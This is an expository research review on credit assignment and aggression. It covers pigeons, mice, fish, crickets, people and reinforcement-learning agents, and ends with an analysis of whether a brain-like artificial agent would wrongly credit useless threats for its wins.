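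Pitts, Hughes and Williams (2019), in *Transitions from rich-to-lean schedules increase attack in a laboratory model*, separated attacks from food in time. Three pigeons pecked a key for food that became available after one, four or eight minutes, and pecks within five seconds of an attack could not earn any. A shield protected the target pigeon. None had attacked in the last five sessions before training, but all attacked once it began, mostly just after eating. They attacked more after a large meal than after a small one. Two attacked most after a large meal when a coloured light signalled that the next would be small, though one of these did so only with the shortest interval. In some cases the attacks continued well into the interval.

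The trigger for these attacks may be a sign that food is a long way off, wherever it comes in the sequence, rather than eating itself. *Control of the temporal location of schedule-induced attack in pigeons* describes birds that had to peck either 25 times or well over 100 times for food. When a signal after 25 pecks showed that many more were needed, they attacked at that signal instead of after eating.

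In *The interrelation between pigeons' schedule-induced aggressive behavior and the recipients' counter-behavior*, Sakuma and Moriyama (2019) put pigeons in pairs separated by transparent shields. One bird in each pair repeatedly received ten food rewards followed by five minutes without food. Three of these four birds pecked the shield more than in sessions without any food, and their partners' pecking tended to rise and fall with theirs. Some of the aggression may therefore have been a response to the other bird's behaviour.

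The case against accidental reinforcement is strong but not quite complete, because a reward might strengthen an attack that happened much earlier. In a learner with an eligibility trace, one step per second, a discount of 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an attack one second after food in the 90-second experiment would receive less than 0.01% of the error from the next feeding. With λ = 1 it would receive 41%, but an act one second before the food would receive 99%, so learning alone would still favour acts later in the interval. Food at the end of the interval could help to maintain early attacks, but it doesn't easily explain why the attacks gather at the start.

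### Attacks trained with food

Pigeons can learn to attack when food depends on it. *Conditioned and unconditioned aggression in pigeons* (Reynolds, Catania and Skinner, 1963) examined this. A later experiment, whose abstract is on the Behaviorist Book Club website, compared trained and induced attacks in the same birds.

When attacks produced food, the birds attacked in the same patterns as pigeons usually peck for food. When food becomes available at fixed times, pigeons pause after eating and then peck more as the next food comes due. Some birds also often attacked just after eating. The researchers then stopped rewarding attacks, and in one condition gave food only after 30 seconds without an attack. Attacks soon became rare. But birds that had earlier attacked just after eating later began doing so again, although attacking could only delay the next meal.

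Attacks that earn food therefore differ from attacks that feeding provokes in their timing and in how they respond to a change in the reward. An observer would need to know both the timing and the response before concluding that an animal that attacks around feeding time has learned to attack for food.

### Do people pick up useless habits?

Experiments with people have found some superstitious behaviour, but much less than Skinner's theory would suggest. Ingvarsson and Fernandez discuss a study by Ono in which 20 students could pull three levers. Rewards arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, at fixed or varying times, regardless of what the students did. Only three students developed a consistent habit.

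More recent experiments by Rey and colleagues also gave college students rewards at varying times. In one experiment, three of nine students temporarily made an unrewarded response more often, but not when the researchers repeated the condition. Overall, rewards were less likely to come after this response than at other times. The researchers measured only a few kinds of response, though, so they could have missed other habits.

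People more readily believe they have control. Aeschleman and colleagues asked participants either to keep the word "good" on a computer screen or to stop the word "bad" from appearing, although nothing they did had any effect. Those who saw "bad" very rarely or never were the most confident that they had found a way to control the screen. An agent that nearly always wins is in a similar position, since it sees few losses that could count against a useless threat. But the study relied on what participants said, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that people may invent a rule and follow it even if the act itself is never reinforced.

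An experiment by Catania and Cutts is closer to a game in which a useless attack comes before a useful move. Participants had two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward about every 30 seconds, and pressing the other never did, yet most people pressed both, possibly because they often switched from the useless button to the working one and then got a reward. When the researchers required a delay between switching buttons and getting a reward, people stopped pressing the useless one. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think the delay may have had other effects, so accidental reinforcement is not the only explanation. In a learning agent, an accurate critic would remove this kind of credit without needing such a delay.

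### Where learning algorithms differ from pigeons

An agent that starts with random settings has no instinctive way of searching for food and no tendency to attack when rewards stop, so its first threat before a win can be pure coincidence. Skinner supposed the same of his birds' behaviour, but a pigeon's acts come largely from its species and its surroundings. A pretrained language model falls somewhere in between, since it may already tend to threaten before it receives any reward.

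Algorithms and pigeons also react differently when an act prevents the reward. One of Timberlake and Lucas's birds kept stepping along the wall although this cancelled its food. If an agent lost every game in which it threatened but still won 60% of those in which it waited, the average push against threatening at p = 0.5 would be 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 per game. This is 12 times the push in the costly contest, so policy-gradient learning would quickly remove the threat.

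Skinner's hopping pigeon eventually stopped when the food stopped. If the agent in the basic contest could no longer win, REINFORCE without a baseline would leave its policy unchanged. A greedy Q-learning agent that had settled on threatening would also continue. If each threat carried a loss of 0.05, however, the agent would gradually give up threatening, with no lucky wins to interrupt the decline. If hopping takes a pigeon some effort, that might explain why the bird gave up and the agents in the basic contest would not.

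The timing of a habit is also weaker evidence that it is superstitious in some algorithms than in animals. Methods with fading traces give more credit to acts shortly before a reward, but GRPO spreads credit evenly across an attempt, so a language model trained with it could learn to make a useless threat at the start of a long attempt.

A more useful clue is how similarly individuals behave. Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons behaved alike, which counted against accidental reinforcement. So did the similarity between the five agents in the game Invest, which all ran to the same side of the map.

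## Do animals and people become more aggressive after wins they did not bring about?

Experimenters can make an animal win a fight by giving it a weak opponent. The animal is then often more likely to win its next fight, even against a stronger rival, and it sometimes attacks sooner or more often. This does not show that it credits its attacks with the earlier win. A surge of testosterone, the arousal of fighting or a higher estimate of its own strength could have the same effect without the animal working out which of its acts mattered. The evidence mostly favours such general changes, though none of the experiments directly tested whether animals credit a particular act.

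### Why ordinary fights cannot settle the question

The winner effect is a higher chance of winning the next contest after winning one. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, use the term only for contests against new opponents, and describe the effect as common but not universal. The restriction matters because a rival that has already lost to an animal may give way the next time.

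Past winners would win more often even if winning changed nothing, because some animals are stronger than others. Suppose half the animals in a population are strong and win 90% of their fights, while the other half are weak and win 30%. Three quarters of the animals that win a first fight are strong, so first-fight winners win 75% of their second fights, while first-fight losers win only 37.5%. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter has to decide at random which animals will win. Even then, the winner has usually also fought, and in many species its testosterone or related hormones (androgens) rise, so the win, the fighting or the hormones could be responsible for what the animal does next.

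An animal can also win more often without becoming more aggressive. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, a study of cockroaches, describes two main explanations of the winner effect. One is that winners give off a signal that discourages rivals, in which case they need not attack more than before. The other is that winners raise their estimate of their own fighting ability. With the chances above, an animal that did not know whether it was strong or weak should put the probability that it is strong at 75% after one win and 96% after three. If an experimenter had rigged those wins, the animal's mistake would be about its own strength rather than about what its attacks achieved.

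### Staged wins in mice

Oyegbile and Marler (2005), in *Winning fights elevates testosterone levels in California mice*, randomly assigned 40 males of this territorial species to have zero, one, two or three wins, with ten mice in each group. Each win came in the mouse's own cage against a smaller, mildly sedated intruder that had lost before. Two days after the last session, each mouse faced a fully alert intruder that was slightly larger and had won a fight the day before. Only the mice with three wins won this test significantly more often than those with none.

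Mice with at least one earlier win attacked sooner, but further wins did not speed them up. Among the 26 residents that won the test, total aggression fell as the number of earlier wins rose, because intruders froze sooner when they faced an experienced winner. That comparison leaves out the residents that lost, and an untrained mouse may have had to fight unusually hard to beat a larger rival. Still, the result is not evidence that winning simply made the mice attack more.

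Oyegbile and Marler arranged for the residents to win, but they counted a mouse as the winner only if it attacked at least three times and its rival responded by avoiding it or freezing. So the mice may have been right if they learned from these fights that attacking works.

Fuxjager, Oyegbile and Marler (2011), in *Independent and Additive Contributions of Postvictory Testosterone and Social Experience*, separated the effect of winning from that of the testosterone surge that normally comes about 45 minutes later. They castrated 65 California mice so that the mice could not produce a surge themselves, and gave them implants that held testosterone at a normal, steady level. On three consecutive days, each mouse either beat a smaller intruder or was only handled, and 30 minutes later received an injection of testosterone or salt water. On the fourth day, it fought a larger rival that had won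 before.

| Treatment on each of three days | Mice | Wins in the test | Attacks in the test, compared with the last group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, then testosterone | 18 | Most | Sooner and more numerous |
| Win, then salt water | 14 | Intermediate | No measurable difference |
| Handling, then testosterone | 17 | Intermediate | Sooner and more numerous |
| Handling, then salt water | 16 | Fewest | – |

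The mice that had testosterone without a win attacked sooner and more often than the controls. They had no earlier attack to credit, so this is a general change of state. The natural surge is also poorly timed for assigning credit, because it comes 45 minutes after a fight and is not tied to any particular attack in it.

By contrast, mice that had won without the surge went on to win more often than the controls, and their rivals showed more submissive behaviour for each attack, but they did not attack measurably sooner or more often. They may have learned to fight more skilfully, which would be learning about particular acts, or they may have become more confident. The experiment does not show which. Fuxjager and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on an animal perceiving itself as the winner, because in California mice its strength seems to depend more on how salient the wins were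 than on how aggressively the mouse fought to get them. If the mice were crediting their attacks for the wins, one might expect the amount of fighting to matter more.

White-footed mice, close relatives of California mice, normally have neither the testosterone surge nor the winner effect. *Species differences in the winner effect disappear* (2011) reports that the two species no longer differed in the winner effect when researchers manipulated testosterone after victories. The white-footed mice evidently could develop the effect but lacked the hormonal response to a win. This too suggests a change of state, which does not require the mice to have credited their attacks for the win.

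### Fights without a winner and wins without a fight

A fish that attacks its reflection fights without winning, because the reflection matches its every move. Dijkstra, Schaafsma and colleagues (2012), in *‘Winner effect’ without winning*, used this to test whether fighting alone makes a fish more likely to win its next fight. They took 40 pairs of male cichlids matched for size, gave one male in each pair a mirror for 15 minutes and the other a sheet of black glass, and then let the two fight. Among the 25 decided fights in which the male with the mirror had responded to its reflection, that male won 18, or 72% (p = 0.042).

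The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. It excludes seven males that were given a mirror but ignored it, and they won three of their fights and lost four. Including them, males given a mirror won 21 of 32 decided fights, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Dijkstra and colleagues point out that the males that ignored the mirror were no more likely to lose than their opponents, so excluding them probably did not select for better fighters, although seven fish are too few to be sure.

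In a second experiment with 25 males, androgen levels were higher in those that had fought their reflection in a mirror. How vigorously a fish had attacked its reflection did not predict whether it won the later fight. These results fit a general readiness to fight. The fish had no win to credit to an attack, unless fighting is itself rewarding. The real fight also began immediately after the mirror was removed, and Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that a longer-lasting effect may require a real victory.

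Other researchers give the outcome more weight. According to *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain*, androgens respond to the perceived outcome of an encounter, not just to fighting. In another cichlid species, fish that had won a fight won about 90% of their next fights, but a treatment that Dijkstra and colleagues identify as androgen-blocking drugs reduced this to chance. They also note that two earlier mirror experiments, one with fish and one with quail, found no androgen response, but those measured hormones in urine and droppings instead of blood.

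An experiment on crickets comes closest to testing a win that the animal did nothing to bring about. In *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, each of 62 crickets that had never fought met a recent loser twice, and the loser retreated without any aggressive interaction. The experimenters then paired these winners with one another. The winners escalated further than inexperienced crickets and fought longer, for a median of 10 seconds instead of 4.5.

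The crickets became more aggressive even though they had not attacked before their rivals retreated. A learner that credited whatever it did before the win, as REINFORCE does, should have become less aggressive. The crickets did jerk their bodies, and 42% sang the song that crickets sing after winning, but these were victory displays. They may have learned that they were strong or that other crickets tend to retreat, rather than anything about an attack. Some of the effect may even have come from meeting another cricket, since the comparison group had met no rivals. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa* reports that drugs blocking the receptors for octopamine, a chemical messenger in insects, removed the winner effect in crickets.

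The effects of winning can also carry over to acts other than fighting. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, male mosquitofish lived for 24 hours with either a smaller rival, which made them winners, or a larger one, which made them losers. They then had to swim past a cylinder to reach females. Winners were more likely than losers to do so, but only if the cylinder held a large rival, so the difference was not general boldness. The difference lasted at least a week. Credit for attacking would not easily explain it, because swimming past a rival is not an attack. Some of the difference may also come from losers becoming more timid.

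### People who won by chance or in rigged games

In two experiments reported in *Winning, losing, mood, and testosterone* (1992), male college students won or lost $5 on a task that depended entirely on chance. Winners were in a better mood afterwards and had higher testosterone than losers, while levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ. A win can therefore affect a man's hormones even if he did nothing to cause it, but the experiments did not measure aggression.

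When winners and losers differ after a contest, part of the difference may be an effect of losing. In *Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort*, researchers manipulated whether men appeared to win or lose a race. Losers' testosterone fell by about 7%, while winners' rose by about 5%, though the rise was just short of statistical significance.

Carré, Campbell and colleagues (2013) did measure aggression in *Changes in testosterone mediate the effect of winning on subsequent aggressive behaviour*. They had 237 students play a boxing or volleyball video game, controlled by body movements, against a computer opponent secretly set to be either very easy or very hard. Each student then played a second game for money, supposedly with another person of the same sex but really with a computer program. Pressing one button 100 times earned a point, and pressing another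 ten times took a point from the partner. Students did not keep the points they stole, so stealing hurt the partner without directly benefiting the student. The program also stole points from the student at random, so the game measured mainly retaliation.

Winning had no overall effect on stealing. Testosterone rose by about 0.7 standard deviations in male winners relative to male losers, but did not differ between female winners and losers. Men whose testosterone rose more also stole more, whether they had won or lost. From the two results in men, Carré and colleagues inferred that winning indirectly increases men's aggression by raising their testosterone.

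Changes in testosterone were only correlated with men's aggression, and accounted for about 7% of its variation. Winners also found the game easier and less frustrating. The results held after Carré and colleagues adjusted for this, but they note that winners and losers may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they exercised.

The comparison between the two video games is more directly relevant to credit assignment. Students who won at boxing had just been rewarded for throwing punches, while those who won at volleyball had not. If students had credited their wins to aggressive acts, the boxing winners might have been more aggressive afterwards. But the type of game had no significant effect on aggression or testosterone, and it did not significantly change the effect of winning on either. This favours the explanation that winning changes a player's general state. The result is not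 decisive, because players may well learn that punches win a boxing game without concluding that they should steal points.

### A model in which animals learn to be aggressive

Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, modeled animals that learn whether to act aggressively through actor-critic reinforcement learning. The simulated animals live in groups of eight and meet in pairs for contests of several rounds. In each round, an animal chooses between an aggressive act, A, and a submissive act, S. It has an observation of its own strength relative to its rival's. Real differences in strength account for about half of the variation in these observations, and error accounts for the rest.

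The animal perceives a reward each time it performs A. If the rival also performs A, the two fight and the animal perceives a penalty, which averages around

exp(rival's strength − own strength)

Fighting an equal therefore brings a penalty of about 1. The penalty rises to about 1.65 if the rival is stronger by 0.5, which is one standard deviation of strength in the population, and falls to about 0.61 if the rival is weaker by the same amount. The size of the reward for A is inherited and evolves over thousands of generations, along with the learning rates.

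What the animal learns goes into its preference for A:

preference = f × general weight + (1 − f) × weight for this rival + γ × observation

Here γ is the influence of the observation, and f, between 0 and 1, is the degree of generalisation. The preference determines the probability of A in the same way as in the contest. Suppose f is 0.5, the observation is neutral, and both weights have risen from 0 to 2 through easy encounters with one weak rival. The animal now has a preference of 2 against that rival and performs A 88% of the time. Against a stranger, only the general weight applies, so its preference is 1 and it performs A 73% of the time, up from 50% at the start. This carry-over produces the winner effect. A loser learns in the opposite direction and becomes more submissive towards strangers.

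Leimar and Bshary tested this by simulating fights between experienced animals and inexperienced rivals of equal strength. Top-ranked animals won more than half of these fights, and low-ranked animals lost by a wider margin. Raising f from its evolved value to 0.5 strengthened both effects. Evolved generalisation can be quite weak. In one case in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, which uses the same kind of learning, f averaged about 0.08. At that value, and with a general weight of 2, the animal would perform A against a stranger only 54% of the time.

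The animals in the model do not credit an attack merely because it came before a win. They perceive the reward for A immediately, so they never have to trace a win back to earlier acts. Their reproductive success depends on the rank they reach, but this affects learning only through the evolution of traits such as f. An animal that is aggressive towards a rival that would have submitted anyway still gets the reward and becomes more likely to perform A. It credits its aggression correctly, because the reward is for aggression itself, as when a designer rewards an agent for every hit.

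Generalisation can still mislead the animal. An encounter may be easy because the animal is strong or because its rival is weak, and only the animal's own strength carries over to the next contest. In the model, the animal's strength and its rival's vary equally, so generalising a little makes sense. But if an experimenter supplies only weak rivals, the animal will be too aggressive towards a strong one. A simple critic can likewise generalise value from useful attacks to useless ones.

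A winner effect can arise without any learning about acts. In DomWorld, a computer model described in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, each animal has a single dominance score that rises when it wins. Its chance of winning a fight is its score divided by the sum of both animals' scores. An animal whose score has risen from 1 to 1.5 would beat a newcomer with a score of 1 in 60% of fights instead of 50%, although the model keeps no record of how it won. A higher chance of winning therefore does not by itself show that an animal has credited its attacks for earlier wins.

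### What dopamine does after a win

Many researchers regard dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, as a teaching signal for learning from rewards. If wins reinforce attacks, dopamine is an obvious candidate for the mechanism. *Dopamine modulation of aggression* (Dai and Lin, 2025) reviews some evidence consistent with this. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and motivation, dopamine rises when a mouse attacks and wins, and falls when it is attacked and loses. Drugs that block dopamine receptors also prevent the usual increase in aggression after winning.

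The timing of the signal fits less well. In an experiment that Dai and Lin describe, researchers stimulated dopamine fibres in the same region while mice were losing fights. The mice became more likely to fight back, but the effect was the same whether or not the stimulation came as they fought back. If dopamine had been reinforcing that act from moment to moment, the timing should have mattered. Dai and Lin conclude that dopamine in this region signals whether a social experience is good or bad, which then changes how the mouse reacts to that opponent.

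Mahadevia, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine promotes aggression in mice*, found that dopamine can make mice more aggressive without rewarding them. When they used light to activate dopamine fibres in the lateral septum, a region that normally restrains aggression, mice fought for longer but did not prefer the place where they received the stimulation. When they activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens instead, mice preferred the place where they received it but did not fight more. But the experiment measured fighting during stimulation, so it does not rule out slower learning from rewards that follow an attack.

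Mice do seem to learn something over repeated fights. Dai and Lin report that activating or silencing midbrain dopamine cells robustly changed aggression in male mice with less than three days of fighting experience, but not in those with more than eight. Inexperienced mice whose midbrain cells could not make dopamine failed to attack consistently over eight days of encounters, whereas experienced fighters with the same defect remained highly aggressive. A dopamine-blocking drug reduced attacks by novices but not by mice that had won 20 daily fights.

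Dai and Lin propose that dopamine temporarily loosens a network of inhibitory cells in the septum, and that repeated fighting gradually weakens this network until aggression no longer depends on dopamine. But these mice usually both fought and won, so it is unclear whether the lasting change depends on winning.

Attacking may also be rewarding in itself. Dai and Lin describe mice that learned to press a lever for the chance to attack a weaker opponent. Such a mouse could correctly learn to attack more often even if its attacks had no effect on who won. To test whether an animal credits its attacks by mistake, an experimenter could make rivals retreat at times set by a clock, much as Skinner delivered food, and give the animal two forms of attack that it finds equally rewarding. If only the form that happened to come just before a retreat became more frequent, a general rise in aggression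 could not explain the difference.

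## How do brains assign credit, and would a brain-like artificial agent make this mistake?

Macaques and people assign credit in more than one way. One kind of learning ties a reward to the choice that caused it, while a cruder kind also credits other choices made around the same time. People credit those other choices even when they know the choices made no difference. An artificial agent that learned as brains do would probably make the same mistake and credit useless threats for a win, though nobody has built one to test this.

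### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Dopamine's role in fighting is still unclear, but researchers know more about its role in learning about food and other simple rewards. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the leading theory to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague. Most of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques (55% to 80%) fired more after an unexpected reward, did not react to a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. The TD error behaves in the same way, so the 1997 paper proposed that dopamine carries such an error and drives learning.

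Prediction errors explain blocking, a finding that closeness in time alone cannot explain. Leon Kamin trained rats until one signal reliably predicted an outcome, then presented a second signal along with it. The rats learned almost nothing about the second signal, although the outcome followed it just as closely, because the first signal already predicted the outcome and there was no error to learn from. When Steinberg and colleagues later stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during this kind of training, the rats did learn about the added signal, which shows that dopamine can cause learning.

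Blocking can protect an animal from crediting a useless threat, but only if the animal learns about its rival's weakness first. Suppose a player threatens every weak rival, so weakness and the threat always occur together, and predicts its chance of winning by adding up a value for each. If it learned about weakness first, weakness has a value of 0.9 and the threat has a value of zero. If it learns about both together and equally fast, each ends up with 0.45. Both sets of values predict the results equally well, so no error remains to correct the second set. The player would have to wait instead of threatening some weak rivals to find out that the threat adds nothing.

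### A trace that lasts a few seconds

Dopamine often arrives after the act that earned the reward, so it can strengthen the right connections between neurons only if those connections still carry a mark of their recent activity. Neuroscientists call this mark a synaptic eligibility trace, and it serves the same purpose as the fading record in TD(λ).

Yagishita and colleagues found such a trace in neurons of the nucleus accumbens. As *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes, they imitated an incoming signal at a spine, a tiny bump where a neuron receives signals from others, and made the neuron fire three times immediately afterwards. They repeated this pairing ten times in about a second and stimulated dopamine fibres for 0.3 seconds at various delays. After 15 rounds, they measured the spine's volume, which indicates the connection's strength. *Signaling models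 for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) reports that dopamine enlarged spines only if it came within a few seconds of the paired activity. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* puts the window at roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds.

Results from living animals are similar. In *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, connections grew stronger when a signal associated with reward began one second after the paired activity, but not when rewarding brain stimulation came on its own after two seconds. Animals can learn behaviours over longer delays. According to *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, they typically learn to lick or press a lever for rewards that come 1 to 3 seconds later, and to approach something for rewards 10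 to 60 seconds later.

A trace this short could easily lead the brain to credit a needless last blow, struck a second before a rival gave up. To credit a threat made a minute before the win, the brain would also need a memory of the threat or a chain of learned predictions leading from the threat to the win.

### How mice narrow down the credit

In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) watched this process from start to finish. They put motion sensors on mice moving freely in an open box, and software sorted each mouse's movements into more than 30 kinds of act. Whenever a mouse performed one chosen act, a laser immediately shone light on its dopamine neurons. The light activated these neurons in 15 mice, but the neurons of ten others did not respond to it.

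After only 10 to 15 stimulations, the mice performed the chosen act more often. They also did more of the similar acts and more of the acts they had tended to do in the 1.2 seconds before stimulation. Acts that usually came after stimulation did not increase. With repetition, most of the other acts that had increased became rarer again, and the chosen act came to dominate.

Tang and colleagues then required the mice to perform two acts in order, with any delay and any other behaviour allowed in between. Fourteen of the 15 mice learned the sequence, but those that had naturally left longer gaps between the two acts took more sessions. These slower mice first narrowed their behaviour down to the second act. They did the same for the first act only once it regularly occurred within a few seconds of the stimulation.

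So dopamine at first reinforced acts that had no effect, and further experience mostly removed them. But the mice also had an act that always brought stimulation, while the acts around it often occurred without any. In the basic contest, a win follows threatening and waiting equally often, so neither act would stand out. Tang and colleagues also tested something closer to this situation by giving stimulation at random, at the same average rate as before. The mice did not keep up a learned act, but resumed it when stimulation depended on it again. A policy-gradient agent with a strong habit would, on average, have kept performing the act during the random stimulation.

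### Credit that spreads to other choices

The clearest evidence for two kinds of learning comes from monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, trained six macaques to choose among three pictures, each with its own changing probability of a reward. They then removed part of this region in three of them. Each session had 300 choices, and the best picture changed about halfway through.

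The three animals with lesions did about as well as the others in the first half, but clearly worse at finding the new best picture after the switch. They changed their choice 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as before the operation, and they still responded to rises and falls in how often a picture was rewarded, so they were not stuck on the old best picture.

To find out what had gone wrong, Walton and colleagues estimated how each combination of the last five choices and the last five rewards affected the next choice. The lesions had greatly weakened the link between a reward and the choice that earned it. But rewards still strengthened slightly earlier choices, and even slightly later ones, as much as they had before the lesions.

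If an animal with a lesion had chosen picture A many times, then tried B and got a reward, it became more likely to return to A. The longer the run of A, the stronger the effect. A reward for A also made the animal more likely to stay with B if it chose B next. It did not become more likely to choose picture C, which it had not chosen recently, so the animals were not just choosing at random. Animals without lesions also spread some credit to neighbouring choices, but they usually gave more to the choice that earned the reward.

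In the contest, a player with the same impairment might threaten many times in a row, wait once, win, and go back to threatening because of that win. Spreading credit does not favour threats on average, since it works the same way for a habit of waiting, but it does make a disadvantage look smaller. If half the credit for each result goes to the act just before it and half to the average of recent acts, a player that threatens half the time in the costly contest would value threatening at about 0.563 and waiting at about 0.588. That difference is half the true difference of 0.05.

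Earlier lesion experiments may have led researchers to the wrong conclusion about where the precise learning takes place. Klein-Flügge, Bongioanni and Rushworth (2022), in *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, report that monkeys with a lesion of the orbitofrontal cortex can still adapt when the best choice changes if the lesion spares nearby nerve fibres. The earlier lesions may therefore have cut off a neighbouring region.

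In *Ultrasound modulation of macaque prefrontal cortex selectively alters credit assignment–related activity*, Folloni, Fouragnan and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by disrupting the brain temporarily. In four macaques, they aimed 40 seconds of ultrasound at area 47/12o, on the border between the orbital and the lower outer parts of the frontal cortex. The animals then learned about three pictures, offered two at a time. Each animal did five sessions after ultrasound and five without it.

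After ultrasound, a reward did less to make an animal repeat the choice that had earned it (p < 0.0001), and the animals earned fewer rewards per session (p = 0.02). They moved away from failed choices about as much as before. Ultrasound to another part of the frontal cortex had no such effects. The animals also kept a more general habit of repeating recent choices when rewards had been frequent and switching when rewards had been scarce. A player that relied on this habit would keep threatening during a winning streak, whatever was causing the wins.

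### People who know the rule

An animal might spread credit because it has not understood the task. Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016) largely ruled out this explanation in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* by telling people exactly how rewards worked. Shapes crossed a screen one at a time, and 30 participants could select any of them at a small cost. If a selection earned a reward, it came three seconds later, often after the participant had made another choice. Participants knew about the delay and had practised with it. Other rewards, in a different colour, came at random, and participants knew to ignore them.

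Participants mostly learned correctly. When a reward came about three seconds after they selected a shape, they became much more likely to select that shape again. But a reward also made them more likely to repeat choices made in the second and a half before it, which could not have caused it. It did not make them more likely to repeat choices made about four seconds before it, so poor timing around the three-second mark does not fully explain the error.

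Participants also gave undeserved credit to shapes they had chosen often. If they had often selected shape A during the last 30 shapes, a reward earned by selecting B or C could make them more likely to select A. When random rewards were frequent, participants selected every kind of shape more often. In brain scans of 23 participants, those whose outer orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to rewards they had earned tended to misplace less credit.

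The most recent evidence concerns features of a choice rather than neighbouring choices. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) had 504 people choose between two colours for small amounts of money. The chance of a reward depended on the colour, and the computer randomly chose which colour appeared on the left. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. Some also heard a story in which the wind scattered coloured leaves and a wizard paid only for certain colours.

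Ben-Artzi and colleagues then looked at cases where neither of the two previous colours was on offer, so the last result was no guide to the next choice. Participants were slightly more likely to choose the same side again after a reward (47% to 48% of the time) than after no reward (43% to 44%). A model fitted to the choices of participants who heard the story gave 94% of the weight to colour and 6% to side.

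Practice did not remove the error. Another 158 people did the task 600 times over three days, and the effect of the last reward on their choice of side was larger on the third day than on the first. When the rules changed so that only position mattered, people credited colour, and the effect was larger. They chose the same colour again 61% of the time after a reward and 47% of the time after no reward. The results were similar when the chosen position or colour was no longer visible by the time the reward appeared.

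People who gave more credit to the irrelevant feature chose the better option less often and earned less, and simulated learners showed the same pattern. These people also tended to do worse on a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly. Ben-Artzi and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have held a mistaken theory of the task despite passing the quiz. This possibility is hard to rule out, but it does not easily explain why the effect persisted over three days in which side never predicted anything.

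Like the side of the screen, a threat in the basic contest is part of what the player does and often comes before a win, but it does not affect the result. If people cannot fully ignore the side of the screen, they probably cannot fully ignore a threat either, even after being told that it does nothing.

### Byrnes's account of a brain-like agent

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has asked how these processes would work in a brain-like artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human abilities that learns and forms motives on the same principles as the brain. In Byrnes's account, one system generates thoughts, which can include anything the agent perceives, remembers, plans or does. Other systems, called thought assessors, learn from experience to predict what each thought will lead to, such as pain, a sweet taste or something generally good. A more primitive steering system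 supplies the actual results that the assessors learn from, keeps the thoughts they rate highly and drops the others.

As a first approximation, the brain assigns credit to whatever thought is active when the result arrives. The assessors take the current thought as input, so when a prediction turns out wrong, learning changes the value of the concepts in that thought. People don't choose where the credit goes, and someone who wins a prize may come to feel good about their hard work or about the lucky clothes they were wearing.

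Byrnes adds that each assessor may receive information from only part of the brain, which would give it a built-in bias, or prior, about possible causes. Rats, for example, readily learn that a sound predicts a shock and that a taste predicts nausea, but they don't readily link sounds to nausea or tastes to shocks. Timing also matters. If a person gets punched while thinking about a television programme, their attention has to move to the punch before the brain assigns credit, or the programme will come to seem painful. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly manages this, perhaps with a slight false association. Some traces last much longer than a few seconds, since nausea can put a person off something they tasted hours earlier.

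The first concept that predicts a result well also tends to keep its credit, because it leaves no error that would shift credit to an equally good predictor. A better predictor can still displace it. For example, a player that threatens every weak rival will tend to credit its wins to the threat or to the rival's weakness, whichever it learned about first.

### A win that arrives during the thought of a threat

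No experiment has tested how this account applies to useless aggression, so the following example is an inference. Suppose a brain-like agent is considering a threat against one rival when it learns that it has won an earlier contest against another. The threat cannot have contributed to that win, because the agent has not made it yet. But if the agent's attention does not move quickly enough, the thought of threatening gets some of the credit.

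That thought contains three concepts: the act itself, such as raising a weapon, the plan to frighten this rival into backing down, and the more general idea of dominating others. Suppose the agent expected to win with probability 0.6, so the win produces an error of +0.4, and suppose each active concept gains a tenth of that error. Each concept then gains 0.04, and the whole thought becomes more attractive by 0.12. A later plan to dominate a different rival in some other way shares only the general idea, so it becomes more attractive by 0.04.

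Crediting the act would have the narrowest effect, though it would also reinforce similar acts, as dopamine did in Tang and colleagues' mice. Crediting the plan would matter mainly when the agent met the same or a similar rival. Crediting the idea of dominating could influence the widest range of decisions, including some that involve no threat. Its value may also be the hardest to correct, because the idea would keep gaining value from situations where dominating a rival helps.

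One such win would not make the agent more aggressive in the long run. If news of a loss arrived during the same thought, the error would be −0.6 and each concept would lose 0.06. With wins 60% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average. A bias would arise if the agent tended to think about dominating when it was already likely to win, for example when it was ahead, and the assessor received no information about who was ahead. The assessor would then credit the thought for the effect of the advantage, just as a critic without information about the rival's strength overvalues threats in the sighted contest. The built-in priors in Byrnes's account could keep this information from the assessor, although they could also prevent the bias if they kept out thoughts about dominating.

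### What could correct the mistake

Acting on the thought would correct part of the error. An agent that found threats attractive would make more of them, and the results would bring its estimate of their value back towards 0.6. But like a greedy Q-learning agent, it would learn little about waiting unless it sometimes waited.

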